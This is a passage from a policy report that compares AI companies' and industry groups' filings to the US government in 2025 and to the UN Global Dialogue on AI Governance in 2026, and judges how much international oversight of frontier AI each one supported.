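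Companies could also comment through coalitions. AI Progress (2025), a group that defends AI developers' interpretation of copyright law, sent its own comment and listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among its members. Anthropic's own filing doesn't discuss copyright, so anyone who read only that filing wouldn't learn that the company belonged to a group advocating on the subject.

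### OpenAI's partnership at home and tiers abroad

Lehane (2025) signed OpenAI's filing of 13 March and presented most of its proposals as ways to compete with China. He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model showed how narrow the American lead had become. A proposal for an international body that included China would have fitted poorly with this argument.

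His main regulatory proposal was a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government. Participating companies would keep officials informed about their models' risks and capabilities, and federal agencies would provide secure premises for testing. In return, the government would offer classified intelligence about threats, easier access to federal contracts, and protection from some legal liability. The Commerce Department would run the partnership, perhaps by remaking the US AI Safety Institute, the federal office that tested frontier models by agreement with their developers.

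The liability protection included preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane's example was SB 1047, a California bill on the largest models, which the governor had already vetoed in September 2024. He counted 781 AI bills before state legislatures that year and acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could preempt state law. Because companies could stay out of the partnership without breaking any federal rule, the proposal would have removed state duties from participants without adding binding federal ones, less than two years after Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing system.

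Most of what OpenAI said about other countries was in its proposals on export controls. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration had issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and capped how many advanced chips most of them could buy. Lehane wanted to keep the tiers and change who belonged in them:

- Tier I would take in US allies and other countries that committed to "democratic AI principles" and posed little risk of passing chips on. OpenAI wanted to remove the caps on their computing power.
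- Tier II would cover only countries that had failed to stop the diversion of controlled chips or other American technology to Tier III. They would face stricter security requirements and could earn promotion.
- Tier III would consist of China and a few countries aligned with it, which could not obtain "democratic AI systems" at all.

This arrangement trades access for compliance, as did the forum Altman proposed in July 2026, but in the 2025 version the US government alone would write the conditions and judge who met them. The conditions covered chip smuggling, data-centre security and whether a government used AI in ways that "promote more freedoms for their citizens". They applied to the countries buying American technology rather than to OpenAI, and did not include safety tests for models.

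The filing contains only the ban on sales to China. The ban does not rule out safety talks with China, so it is compatible with Lehane's support in May 2026 for a global body that included China.

Two passages deal with foreign rules. In the first, Lehane asked the government to keep representing American companies' interests in standards bodies and to "encourage global regulators to adopt pro-growth safety and security policies". He did not define "pro-growth", which could mean light regulation or just predictable regulation, but either way he was asking the government to influence existing regulators. The second passage, on copyright, is more hostile. Lehane criticised EU law and a British proposal that let rights holders keep their work out of training data, then asked the government to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their legal regimes on American AI companies.

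OpenAI's filing uses the word "safety" three times, though Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* counted it once. One use is in the name of the AI Safety Institute, and the other two are in the sentence about standards bodies and foreign regulators, which concerns policy abroad. Platformer was still right that OpenAI said very little about safety.

The proposal closest to an international institution was a "Compact for AI" among US allies and partners. Its main purpose was to ease access to capital and supply chains for data centres. Members would also agree to "some common standards to safeguard data centers and the technology", and the compact could grow into a network that competed with China's infrastructure alliances. Those common standards support a rating of step two on the oversight scale, with membership for allies only. They seem mostly meant to protect American technology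 from theft. Lehane described no secretariat, no tests of models and no way to check whether members kept to the standards.

The filing is much closer to Altman's *Washington Post* op-ed of July 2024 than to OpenAI's 2023 essay on superintelligence. Lehane took up three of the four tasks that the op-ed set for a US-led coalition. The fourth, the only one about oversight, was to find new ways for the world to agree on norms for AI, and he offered no real counterpart to it.

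### Anthropic's case for testing and tighter chip controls

Anthropic (2025) filed a week earlier, on 6 March. It expected systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines to arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and asked the government to prepare for them as a matter of national security.

It mainly asked that federal agencies be able to assess any powerful model, foreign or domestic, for dangerous capabilities. It also asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute and build on the institute's agreements with companies. NIST, the federal standards agency, would develop the tests with the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and the developers. Testing would require classified computing facilities and a permanent staff who understood both AI and national security.

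Anthropic went beyond voluntary testing in one sentence, which said that "developers like Anthropic should be required" to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence that AI systems posed them. It immediately added that the government first needed the capacity to produce and weigh such evidence. The requirement therefore depended on a finding that nobody could yet make, and Anthropic didn't say how much evidence would be enough. As evidence of its own, it reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had shown what it called concerning improvements in supporting aspects of biological weapons development, and that R1 had answered most of Anthropic's questions about such weapons even when the malicious purpose was plain.

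This conditional duty was a bolder request than anything OpenAI or Google asked of the federal government. The administration had just revoked an order that imposed requirements on developers, and Anthropic raised the prospect of a new requirement. It also defended the AI Safety Institute, which Platformer described at the time as "being gutted", and asked officials to use a Biden-era memorandum on AI and national security. Anthropic was therefore not simply leaving out every idea the White House might dislike. It may have thought international oversight, unlike testing, was a lost cause, or it may have cared about oversight less.

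In its filing, Anthropic mentioned two existing examples of international cooperation on AI safety. It said it had confirmed its findings on biological risk through voluntary exercises with the American and British safety institutes, and it cited the International AI Safety Report in a footnote. Both would count as step one on the oversight scale, but Anthropic used them as evidence of danger and did not ask the US government to fund, join or extend either.

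Anthropic's requests concerning other countries were about chips. It wanted the United States to restrict sales of the H20, an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market that export rules did not cover at the time, and to give more money to the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls. The diffusion rule let buyers in Tier II countries order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review. Anthropic thought smugglers could exploit this and suggested a lower limit.

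Anthropic also proposed formal agreements between governments. A country with a high risk of chip smuggling would have to sign one before it could host data centres with more than 50,000 chips from US companies. The country would align its export controls with those of the US, take security measures against smuggling to China, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. This was the most demanding international commitment in any of the three filings. It falls outside the oversight scale because it would bind the host country and not restrict Anthropic's own models. But it shows that Anthropic was willing to ask the US government for binding agreements with other countries when it thought the subject warranted them.

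The same is true of its proposal on intelligence. Anthropic wanted frontier AI companies to work systematically with US intelligence agencies and their partners in the Five Eyes, the alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, to monitor what adversaries could do with AI. The alliance would not check on the companies themselves.

Platformer's columnist, Casey Newton, who disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, thought the company was expressing its usual concerns about AI risk in terms of national security to make them acceptable to Trump. If he was right, this choice also affected which institutions Anthropic could propose, because a biological threat described as a danger to the United States rather than to humanity calls for a response from American agencies rather than an international one. One request in the filing hints at a different kind of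 danger. Anthropic wanted the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence to study the security requirements for keeping control of "highly agentic models", meaning systems that act with little human direction.

Anthropic's filing has no place on the scale because it proposes no international arrangement to assess developers or set rules for them. Amodei's statement after the Paris summit that winter had not called for a new international body either, so the filing departs less from what he was saying then than one might expect.

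### Google's proposal to test once

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), dated 13 March, gave one of its three main headings to international policy, more than either of the other companies did. Google asked the US government to support "market-driven" technical standards and to build on the Commerce Department's role in ISO. It named ISO 42001, a standard on managing AI, as one that governments should follow. It also asked the government to argue for the US approach at the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

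Google wanted the United States and "aligned countries" to jointly develop standards and agree on risk thresholds for the most capable models. Risk thresholds are the levels of dangerous capability at which a developer should take extra precautions. This request concerns model safety, so it is more relevant to international oversight than OpenAI's compact.

The most developed idea was "home government" testing. A company whose model had capabilities critical to national security would work with its own government on a narrow scientific assessment. Other governments would recognise the result under reciprocal agreements, and the company could then enter their markets without another government evaluation. Google called this "test once, run everywhere".

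Many countries could not test a frontier model themselves, so they would gain an assessment they now lack. Countries that can run their own tests would be asked to give them up, and Google said it wanted to avoid duplicate testing before release. Other countries would have to trust the home government, which may want its own companies to succeed. European aviation regulators faced this problem after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. They had long relied heavily on American certification of American aircraft, but they insisted on their own review before the MAX could fly again.

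Google's wording clearly supports step two. The proposal resembles step three in that access to foreign markets would depend on a test result, but no outside body would check the home government's work. Google also asked that NIST's own evaluations for major AI risks be voluntary, so other countries might be accepting the results of tests that American law did not require. An agreement that let foreign governments examine the tests, or refuse a model that failed them, would have reached step three.

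Google wanted the government to loosen its existing export controls. It supported their security aims but said the diffusion rule placed disproportionate burdens on American cloud providers such as itself. The three companies' views of that rule fit their business interests fairly well. Google sells computing capacity around the world, while Anthropic sells access to its models and buys most of its computing from others, so tighter limits on chip sales would cost Anthropic less.

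Google was also the most direct about foreign regulation. It asked Washington to "combat" foreign AI barriers and wrote that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on AI model development. It opposed disclosure rules, such as those under consideration in the EU, that would expose developers' trade secrets or help attackers. In the US, it wanted a single federal framework for frontier models that would preempt state laws.

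Google's sentence on checkpoints comes closer than anything else in the three March filings to arguing against strong international oversight. Google was writing about national governments and did not mention an IAEA-style body. But an inspectorate that examined models above some threshold during development would be a regulatory checkpoint in the ordinary sense, and having several governments run it would hardly make it more acceptable to Google. The word "generally" leaves room for exceptions, and a company could think that a future superintelligent system warranted an exception.

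The clearest contrast between a speech and a filing in early 2025 was at Google. A month before Google filed, Hassabis was still describing his proposed international research centre and IAEA-like monitor, but Google proposed neither to the US government. A change of mind in so short a time is unlikely. The difference may be because Hassabis, who runs a laboratory inside Google, did not sign the filing and was talking about systems that did not yet exist.

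Google's blog summary of the filing kept the points about standards, work with aligned countries and foreign barriers, but left out home-government testing. The omission suggests that Google did not see it as one of its main requests, though the idea may have been too technical for a short post.

### Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI

This report takes the other companies' positions from press accounts, which can show what a company asked for but are poor evidence of what it left out.

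Microsoft concentrated on infrastructure, skills and data. According to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025), it wanted faster permits for data centres and energy projects, and it supported NIST and the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give researchers access to computing power and data. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* adds that it wanted the government to release more publicly funded data for training and supported laws against deepfake fraud. Neither article reports Microsoft's views on international standards, export controls or foreign regulation. However, Microsoft had already made its position on export controls public in a late February blog post, in which Brad Smith urged the administration to loosen the diffusion rule's limits on friendly countries in the middle tier.

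Meta devoted most of its filing to open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It argued that export controls on them would take the United States out of the race with China and let companies such as DeepSeek set the global standard. PYMNTS reports that Meta also asked officials to resist pressure to restrict open models and warned about the cost of differing state laws. Platformer, which obtained the filing from Meta, found that the word "safety" did not appear in it. Strict international oversight would probably have to restrict the open releases Meta was defending, because inspectors have no practical way to recall a model once developers have published it.

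Amazon, which develops its own models and is a large investor in Anthropic, asked the White House to lead internationally by promoting "global regulatory interoperability" through international standards, according to PYMNTS. Interoperability here means that a company could satisfy several countries' rules with much the same tests and paperwork. The request is on step two. Like Google's testing proposal, it would make rules easier to comply with across borders but would not necessarily make them stricter.

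None of these round-ups mentions a filing by xAI. Its owner, Elon Musk, was working in the Trump administration at the time and could reach officials more directly than through a public comment.

### The filings compared

In the table, "not reported" means that the press accounts give no position.

| Company | International AI body | International standards | Coordination with allies | Export controls | Binding duties at home | Step |
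|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | US influence in standards bodies; common security standards | Compact for AI; joint bans on Chinese AI hardware | Keep three tiers, enlarge Tier I, remove its caps | None; voluntary partnership, preemption | 2 |
| Anthropic | None | None; security standards from NIST only | Anti-smuggling agreements; Five Eyes intelligence | Tighten | Testing, if evidence shows critical risks | None |
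| Google | None | ISO, OECD, shared risk thresholds | Mutual acceptance of home-government tests | Loosen for US cloud providers | None for frontier models; voluntary tests, preemption | 2 |
| Microsoft | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not placed |
| Meta | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | None on open models | Opposed restrictions on open models | Not placed |
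| Amazon | Not reported | Interoperable rules through standards | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 2 |

Anthropic asked for the most domestic oversight and the least international oversight. These positions may be connected, since a company that wants the US government to test models may see little need for another overseer. OpenAI and Google both asked for standards, but Google wanted them to cover what models can do, whereas OpenAI mostly wanted them to cover the security of buildings and chips.

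Under the requests on step two, countries that are neither close to the United States nor buyers of its technology would have a role only through ISO, which has Chinese members. Google wanted American influence in ISO too, because it thought standards based on American values would help keep foreign governments from imposing protectionist rules.

### Filings after March 2025

The companies' next comments to Washington were on narrower subjects. At the end of April, Anthropic published a comment that supported the diffusion rule and repeated its requests for a lower threshold and more enforcement funding. It also suggested that Tier II countries with secure data centres could obtain more chips through agreements with the US government. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Companies had little reason to discuss the supervision of developers in a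 consultation about who may buy chips, so these comments contain less about international oversight than the March filings do.

Google, IBM, Anthropic and Amazon also commented on the government's plan for AI research and development. Washington Technology's *Industry calls for more research funding, public-private partnerships* (2025) reports that companies wanted the United States to lead the development of standards, along with diverse research investments and partnerships between industry and government. American leadership in standards is compatible with step two, but it concerns who would write the standards more than what they would require.

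Companies had another opportunity to write to the government in the autumn. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) had promised that the administration would ask businesses and the public which federal regulations were holding AI back. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, described the resulting call as one on "regulatory reform". Because the call was about removing American rules, it was an even less natural place than the March consultation to propose international rules.

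Lehane (2025) wrote to the same office on 27 October. He addressed the letter to Kratsios, who had told the UN Security Council a month earlier that the United States rejected global governance of AI. Lehane mainly asked for 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year, to close what he called the "electron gap" with China. He did not mention an international AI body in the 11-page letter.

He did return to foreign rules in a list of tasks for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, which the administration had renamed in June. One task was to "guard against burdensome international regulations" by working with NIST and the State Department to make sure the US was consistently represented in the main international standards bodies, and by advising US companies on how to take part in them.

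The wording is more defensive than in March, when OpenAI had wanted to "encourage" foreign regulators. It also resembles the July plan's complaint that international efforts promote "burdensome regulations", but this is weak evidence that OpenAI was adapting to its reader, because "burdensome" is a standard word in this kind of writing and OpenAI had already used it about state laws in March. Stronger evidence is that OpenAI brought up international regulations unprompted, in an October consultation about federal ones.

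Lehane objected to burdensome regulations, which leaves open whether he would accept others, and he proposed that the United States participate in standards bodies. His request is therefore not an argument against an IAEA-style body. The filing concerns step two and shows a preference for standards that require less of American companies.

In the US, OpenAI still wanted cooperation to be voluntary. It proposed that companies working with CAISI be protected from state laws on frontier safety, and that federal regulation not precede agreed standards. If Congress or an agency did regulate, Lehane wanted accredited assessors to check whether companies met the rules' objectives. So he accepted outside certification for domestic rules nine months before Altman proposed a forum that would make access to AI depend on following international rules.

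Less than four months after this letter, Altman told the New Delhi summit that the world might need "something like an IAEA". No other OpenAI filing and speech covered so far differ so much in emphasis within so short a time. The two are consistent if OpenAI wanted an emergency body for much more powerful future systems and lighter rules for its products until then. But Lehane didn't make that distinction to Kratsios, whose government would have had to agree to such a body. The only international regulation Lehane mentioned was the kind he wanted the United States to guard against.

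## What industry told the United Nations

The UN has twice asked outsiders how the world should govern AI. HLAB-AI, the Secretary-General's advisory body, took comments in early 2024, while it was still deciding whether to recommend an international agency. A second consultation, in the first half of 2026, helped prepare for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Both were about international cooperation, so they gave companies a much better opportunity to ask for international oversight than the White House had in 2025. The most detailed industry submission available from the second consultation came from a trade association, which argued that the Dialogue should not produce binding rules.

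### HLAB-AI and the agency it decided against

Secretary-General António Guterres appointed HLAB-AI in October 2023. Its 39 members served in a personal capacity, and three of them worked at frontier AI companies. James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, was one of the two co-chairs. The other two company employees were Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Natasha Crampton, who led Microsoft's work on responsible AI. No one from Anthropic, Meta or xAI was a member.

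In their interim report of December 2023, the members arranged the possible tasks of international AI governance roughly from soft to hard, starting with regular scientific assessment and ending with monitoring risks and enforcing binding norms. They wrote that they could not rule out a need for such norms. They then asked for written comments and received more than 250. The evidence compared here does not include what individual companies wrote in them. This gap matters because OpenAI had proposed an IAEA-style authority less than a year before, and any comment from OpenAI to a body openly considering one would test the company's commitment better than any of its later filings.

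The final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), did not recommend an international AI agency for the time being. It said that states might have to consider an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. It proposed lighter measures instead, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a fund for poorer countries and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. These belong to steps one and two on the oversight scale. The report doesn't show whether the three executives argued for or against an agency, because the members wrote it jointly.

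Money was probably a constraint too. Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher who sat on HLAB-AI, recalled at the Geneva meeting that Guterres had told the members the UN had little money and few people to help them. An agency with its own inspectors would need much more of both. Zeng's remark is in the UN's *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the first day's plenary.

### The mandate and the questions

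The scientific panel and the policy dialogue became UN institutions. The General Assembly established the Global Dialogue by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The United States did not force a vote, although it publicly rejected UN governance of AI a month later.

Participants in the Dialogue discuss international cooperation, share best practices and hold open discussions. The UN lists no power for it to negotiate rules, inspect anyone or issue decisions. Guterres told the delegates that it covers only civilian AI. The UN describes the Dialogue as a yearly meeting, but its future is uncertain. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts at a Brookings forum in July 2026 noted that the Dialogue had a mandate for only one more session. That session will take place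 in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* announced that the UN was asking for written input before the first Dialogue. The form contained eleven substantive questions and allowed up to 300 words for most answers. No question asked whether the world needed an AI agency, but two left ample room to propose an international body. One asked what outcomes would make the first Dialogue a success, and the other asked what role the Dialogue could play in advancing international cooperation on AI governance.

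Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador to the UN and a co-chair of the Dialogue, said in the UN's *Media stakeout* (2026) that there were more than 1,500 submissions. More than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent the largest share of any group, according to Aneja and Gupta's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first. Most other groups put safety first, IT-Online reported, and more than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July.

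### Filings in a company's own name

Google and Microsoft had written to the UN about digital policy before. Google wrote in *Global Digital Compact* (2023), sent on 31 March, that many modern challenges "can only be effectively addressed by global collaboration across borders". Microsoft (2023) told the same consultation in April that no company, industry or country could solve them alone. Microsoft also commented on the first draft of the Pact for the Future, the 2024 UN agreement that led to the Dialogue, and asked for a commitment to dialogue among governments, companies and civil society. General support for cooperation is easy for a company to give and too vague to place on the scale.

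A search found no submission to the 2026 Dialogue from Google or Microsoft, but it also found no public archive of submissions, so they may well have filed. The search did not cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or xAI, which may also have filed. At a preparatory meeting on 18 March 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association based in Washington, urged the organisers to publish the inputs they received, which would settle the question.

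### CCIA's eleven answers

CCIA filed its own submission at the end of April.

| Question | CCIA's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. What would make the first Dialogue a success? | Industry takes part on an equal footing with governments; participants share best practices and avoid duplicating other forums |
| 2–3. Which themes are most urgent, and why? | Interoperable rules, social and economic effects, safety, capacity-building |
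| 4. What do the themes leave out? | Adoption of AI |
| 5. How do governance gaps affect you? | Divergent rules raise costs; limits on data flows, forced disclosure of source code and some copyright rules hold AI back |
| 6. What role should the Dialogue have in international cooperation? | Promote domestic rules that rest on international standards, with no binding frameworks |
| 7. What should it build on? | The OECD, the G7, other UN work, the Internet Governance Forum |
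| 8. How can stakeholders contribute? | By helping to set the agenda and taking part in small working sessions |
| 9. Who is underrepresented? | Small and medium-sized firms |
| 10. Which formats would work? | Workshops, case studies, contact between sessions |
| 11. What are good examples of policy? | Free data flows, protection of source code, duties limited to higher-risk uses |

The sixth answer matters most for international oversight. CCIA wanted the Dialogue to provide a place for discussion and evidence "without seeking to establish binding frameworks or negotiated outcomes". It thus openly opposed letting this forum make binding international rules, a subject the companies had mostly left out of their filings in Washington a year earlier.

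CCIA's objection applied only to one forum, whose mandate did not include negotiation anyway, so it was partly asking the UN to keep to what governments had already agreed. It also accepted that countries would regulate AI at home. But it did not propose binding powers for any other international body, and all the international standards it recommended were voluntary. The submission as a whole belongs to step two.

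CCIA had taken a slightly harder line at the preparatory meeting in March, where its representative Gabriel Delsol opposed "negotiated outcomes, consensus text, or prescriptive recommendations" (CCIA, 2026). Ruling out consensus text would exclude even a non-binding declaration like the one the Paris summit produced in 2025. Delsol suggested that the chairs instead summarise the views they had heard and collect examples of good practice.

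He also asked the Dialogue to stay out of "tangential and highly technical areas" such as intellectual property. Six weeks later, CCIA used part of its fifth answer to argue against making AI developers pay for publicly available training data. The question was about problems in the respondent's own sector, so the answer was relevant, but it raised a copyright issue that CCIA did not want the UN to discuss.

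Much of the submission reads like a trade-policy paper. CCIA objected to laws that make companies store data or run computing facilities inside a country, and it asked governments not to force companies to disclose source code. The source code request could affect oversight, because inspectors who examine a frontier model may need to see its code or trained parameters. They could do so confidentially, as banking supervisors do with a bank's records, but CCIA didn't say whether it would count confidential access as disclosure. If governments wrote a broad ban on forced disclosure into trade agreements, it could hinder inspection on step four.

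CCIA also sees risk differently from the chief executives. It selected safety as a priority and called it "foundational to the adoption and scaling of AI technologies", but it wanted oversight to focus on higher-risk applications. It cited finance and car-making as industries that already manage such risks. Altman and Amodei have mostly asked for rules based on what a model can do, regardless of how it is used. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be dangerous even if its developer sold it only for customer service. CCIA does not discuss frontier models as a separate category in its answers.

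The form let respondents choose up to four of seven themes, and CCIA left out transparency, accountability and human oversight, which many other respondents ranked highly. Given the limit, the omission is only weak evidence that CCIA thought them unimportant. Its answer on existing initiatives is better evidence of its views. CCIA praised the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative under which developers voluntarily publish reports on how they manage AI risks, because it avoids "more prescriptive or burdensome reporting requirements". The initiative may be losing political support. Tanner and colleagues note that the G7 leaders' texts from the June summit at Évian did not mention it.

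Amazon, Google and Meta have been members of CCIA, but neither its submission nor its March remarks name any members. It is unconfirmed whether those companies were still members in April 2026, or whether OpenAI or Anthropic had joined. The submission is therefore evidence of what an important part of the technology industry told the UN, but it does not show that OpenAI contradicted Altman, who two months later proposed a US-led forum with conditions on access to AI.

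### The joint business statement and the International Chamber of Commerce

Business groups had another chance to influence the Dialogue when it opened on 6 July. The *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asked governments for seven things, mostly to do with spreading the use of AI. The requests include investment in energy and data centres, access to data and computing power, training, support for start-ups, and partnerships between governments and companies. The statement lists no signatories, so it cannot count as the position of any frontier AI company.

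In the statement's governance section, the signatories asked for flexible, risk-based rules, "market-driven standards" and less fragmentation between countries. These requests are close to CCIA's position and fit step two. Unlike CCIA, the signatories did not argue against binding outcomes, and they hardly discussed them. The word "safety" does not appear in the statement.

The two documents differ on data. The joint statement's last request is for policies on which data AI agents, the public and other countries may see, "in order to protect privacy and sovereignty", while CCIA regards many restrictions on moving data across borders as barriers to AI. The joint statement also says that countries should be more than an "endpoint" for AI. An African technology association published the statement, so firms outside the United States may have influenced the wording, but that is a guess.

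The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which represents businesses in UN processes, also took part in the March meeting. Delsol welcomed its comments without describing them. It is unclear what the ICC asked for or whether it also sent a written submission.

### What people said in Geneva

The meeting on 6 and 7 July drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Aneja and Gupta describe the United States as absent, which is fair only as a comment on its representative's rank.

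Guterres asked for more than CCIA wanted. He called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. He also proposed a pledge under which companies would accept safety tests and independent oversight of AI systems that children can use. A pledge is voluntary, and Guterres didn't say who would verify the risks of frontier systems, so his requests clearly support only step two.

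No frontier AI company spoke in the first day's plenary discussion among business, academia and civil society. Whitney Baird, head of the United States Council for International Business, moderated its panel. One panellist, Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University, complained of "AI governance arbitrage", in which people who want data or computing power can go wherever the rules are weakest. Baird replied that fragmented governance reduces users' trust and raises costs for companies. Both thought countries' rules should fit together better, and Guterres combined their complaints when he said that a patchwork of rules "raises costs, divides the world and protects no one".

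The word "fragmentation" appears throughout the industry's documents, but using it doesn't show how strict someone wants the common rules to be. CCIA and Guterres could support the same sentence about interoperability and still disagree about whether developers must follow the resulting rules.

One AI company on the panel, Amini AI, disagreed with CCIA about where data should be kept. Its founder, Kate Kallot, said that critical data has to stay in-country, and described how the firm had digitised millions of government records in Barbados and kept them there, on infrastructure that the government controls. The disagreement followed commercial interests fairly closely, since Amini AI earns money from such projects, while large cloud providers benefit when customers can send their data abroad.

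On the second day, a panellist who works with AI companies said she wanted governance to be "technology informed" (UN, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*). She feared that rules would be out of date by the time governments finished them. But she also thought the world should standardise how it evaluates AI and leave the details of deployment to each industry and country. Standardised evaluation would allow common tests of frontier models, which neither CCIA nor the joint statement raised. Frontier companies may also have spoken in the thematic sessions, so the two plenaries may not include everything they told the Dialogue.

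Jack Clark of Anthropic, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Manyika of Google did join a UN-backed body, the AI for Good Global Commission, which the International Telecommunication Union launched on 2 July. The commission first met in Geneva on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue closed. It brings executives together with heads of state, and its stated priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. Companies that want more customers have an obvious reason to support this work, and they can do so without being supervised or taking a view on oversight.

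### The Co-Chairs' Summary

The Dialogue ended with a summary by its co-chairs rather than a text negotiated by governments. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four areas in which the co-chairs saw views converging:

- AI has great promise for development, provided that countries weigh the opportunities against the risks and build real capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop and govern AI, so closing them requires investment and cooperation.
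- Governments and companies must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and protect children in particular.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a "distinctive convening platform".

None of the four areas includes an international agency, binding rules or Guterres's common baselines for frontier systems. The fourth area includes "interoperable approaches" and "complementarity among existing initiatives", both aims that CCIA had pressed in March and April. The outcome was roughly what CCIA had asked for, but its lobbying in those months doesn't explain it, because the resolution of August 2025 had already made the Dialogue a place for discussion. CCIA says it also sent submissions and testimony while the UN was designing the Dialogue, and it is harder to tell whether those affected the mandate.

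The summary is poor evidence that few participants wanted stricter oversight. The co-chairs were looking for agreement among 163 delegations, several of which want access to AI much more than they want to restrain it, so a proposal could have strong support and still fall outside the areas of convergence.

### Objections to binding outcomes, and the replies

Industry representatives gave three main reasons for keeping the Dialogue to discussion and voluntary standards. The first was to avoid duplicating work done elsewhere. Geneva also hosted the AI for Good summit and a UN forum on the information society that week, and the OECD, the G7 and ISO all work on AI governance. A firm that wants a say in each of these needs staff to attend them, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. One rights advocate on the second day's panel also wanted AI governance to build on two decades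 of experience with internet governance. But most countries have no seat at the G7 or the OECD, so leaving work to those two would exclude these countries from much of it.

CCIA bases its argument about cost on small and medium-sized firms, which it says suffer most when each country has its own rules. In a press release on 30 April, CCIA (2026) quoted its vice president Jonathan McHale as saying that divergent rules and limits on data transfers were "raising costs and constraining access", especially for small firms in emerging economies. The cost is real, because a company with ten employees needs much the same legal advice about a foreign law as one with ten thousand. But this is a reason for common rules and does little to settle whether they should be voluntary. Governments can adopt a voluntary standard in different ways or ignore it, whereas a treaty could commit them to the same requirements.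 A treaty that sets only a minimum would let them add further rules, so some fragmentation would remain. Few small firms train frontier models, so oversight of the kind Altman proposed in 2023 would barely affect them directly.

The third reason, that international rules take too long, seems the strongest to me of the three on the evidence of the Dialogue itself.

HLAB-AI recommended a policy dialogue in September 2024, and delegates met 22 months later for two days. The UN's scientific panel says the software tasks that AI agents can handle double in scale roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, they would have doubled three to five times before the meeting. A treaty with inspectors would presumably take longer, but voluntary principles have also been slow to produce results. Yi Zeng told the plenary that people had been asking the same questions about safe and ethical AI five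 years earlier and had solved none of them. He wanted the Dialogue to produce red lines.

The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) answered the same question about success as CCIA, on the day CCIA announced its filing. It asked for agreed definitions of "AI red lines", meaning uses of AI that are unacceptable because of their risks to human rights, democracy and society. Countries could then refer to them in their own laws. The definitions would not be binding by themselves, but governments would have to negotiate them, so even this fairly modest proposal conflicts with CCIA's.

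CCG and GNI (2026), by contrast, asked for states and companies to make concrete commitments under international law, and for mechanisms to hold them to account. GNI, the Global Network Initiative, is a coalition of companies, investors, academics and rights groups that Google and Microsoft helped to found in 2008. This doesn't mean that either company approved the submission. But inferring a company's view from CCIA's submission alone would be unreliable, since an organisation with similar corporate ties asked for nearly the opposite.

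Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, wanted the Dialogue to separate questions that need more discussion from harms that researchers have already documented. For the documented harms, they proposed mandatory disclosures, accountability requirements and "enforceable red lines" for governments and frontier AI companies. They conceded that the UN lacks the legal authority to enforce any of this. As a partial solution, they proposed helping national regulators and civil society use tools they already have, such as conditions in government contracts. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, similarly suggested in Geneva that governments refuse to buy AI systems from companies that have not met the standards of independent evaluators. A country could do this without a treaty, though a small country's contracts may not be worth enough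 to change how a frontier company behaves.

Some developing countries wanted a different sort of commitment. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called for multilateral commitments to be implemented, with funding and measurable progress. It emphasized helping the Global South build AI capacity, which would place obligations on rich governments more than on developers.

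After the meeting, civil society groups also listed AI uses that concerned them. The list includes social scoring, manipulative design, and AI that increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. Governments would have to negotiate the biological weapons agreement that Amodei requested in September, so on this subject he was closer to the civil society groups than to CCIA.

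## What the companies asked of the European Union

CCIA asked the UN not to make binding rules, but the UN had no mandate to make them. The European Union already has binding rules for frontier models and officials who can enforce them, so a company that dislikes international oversight has much more reason to object there.

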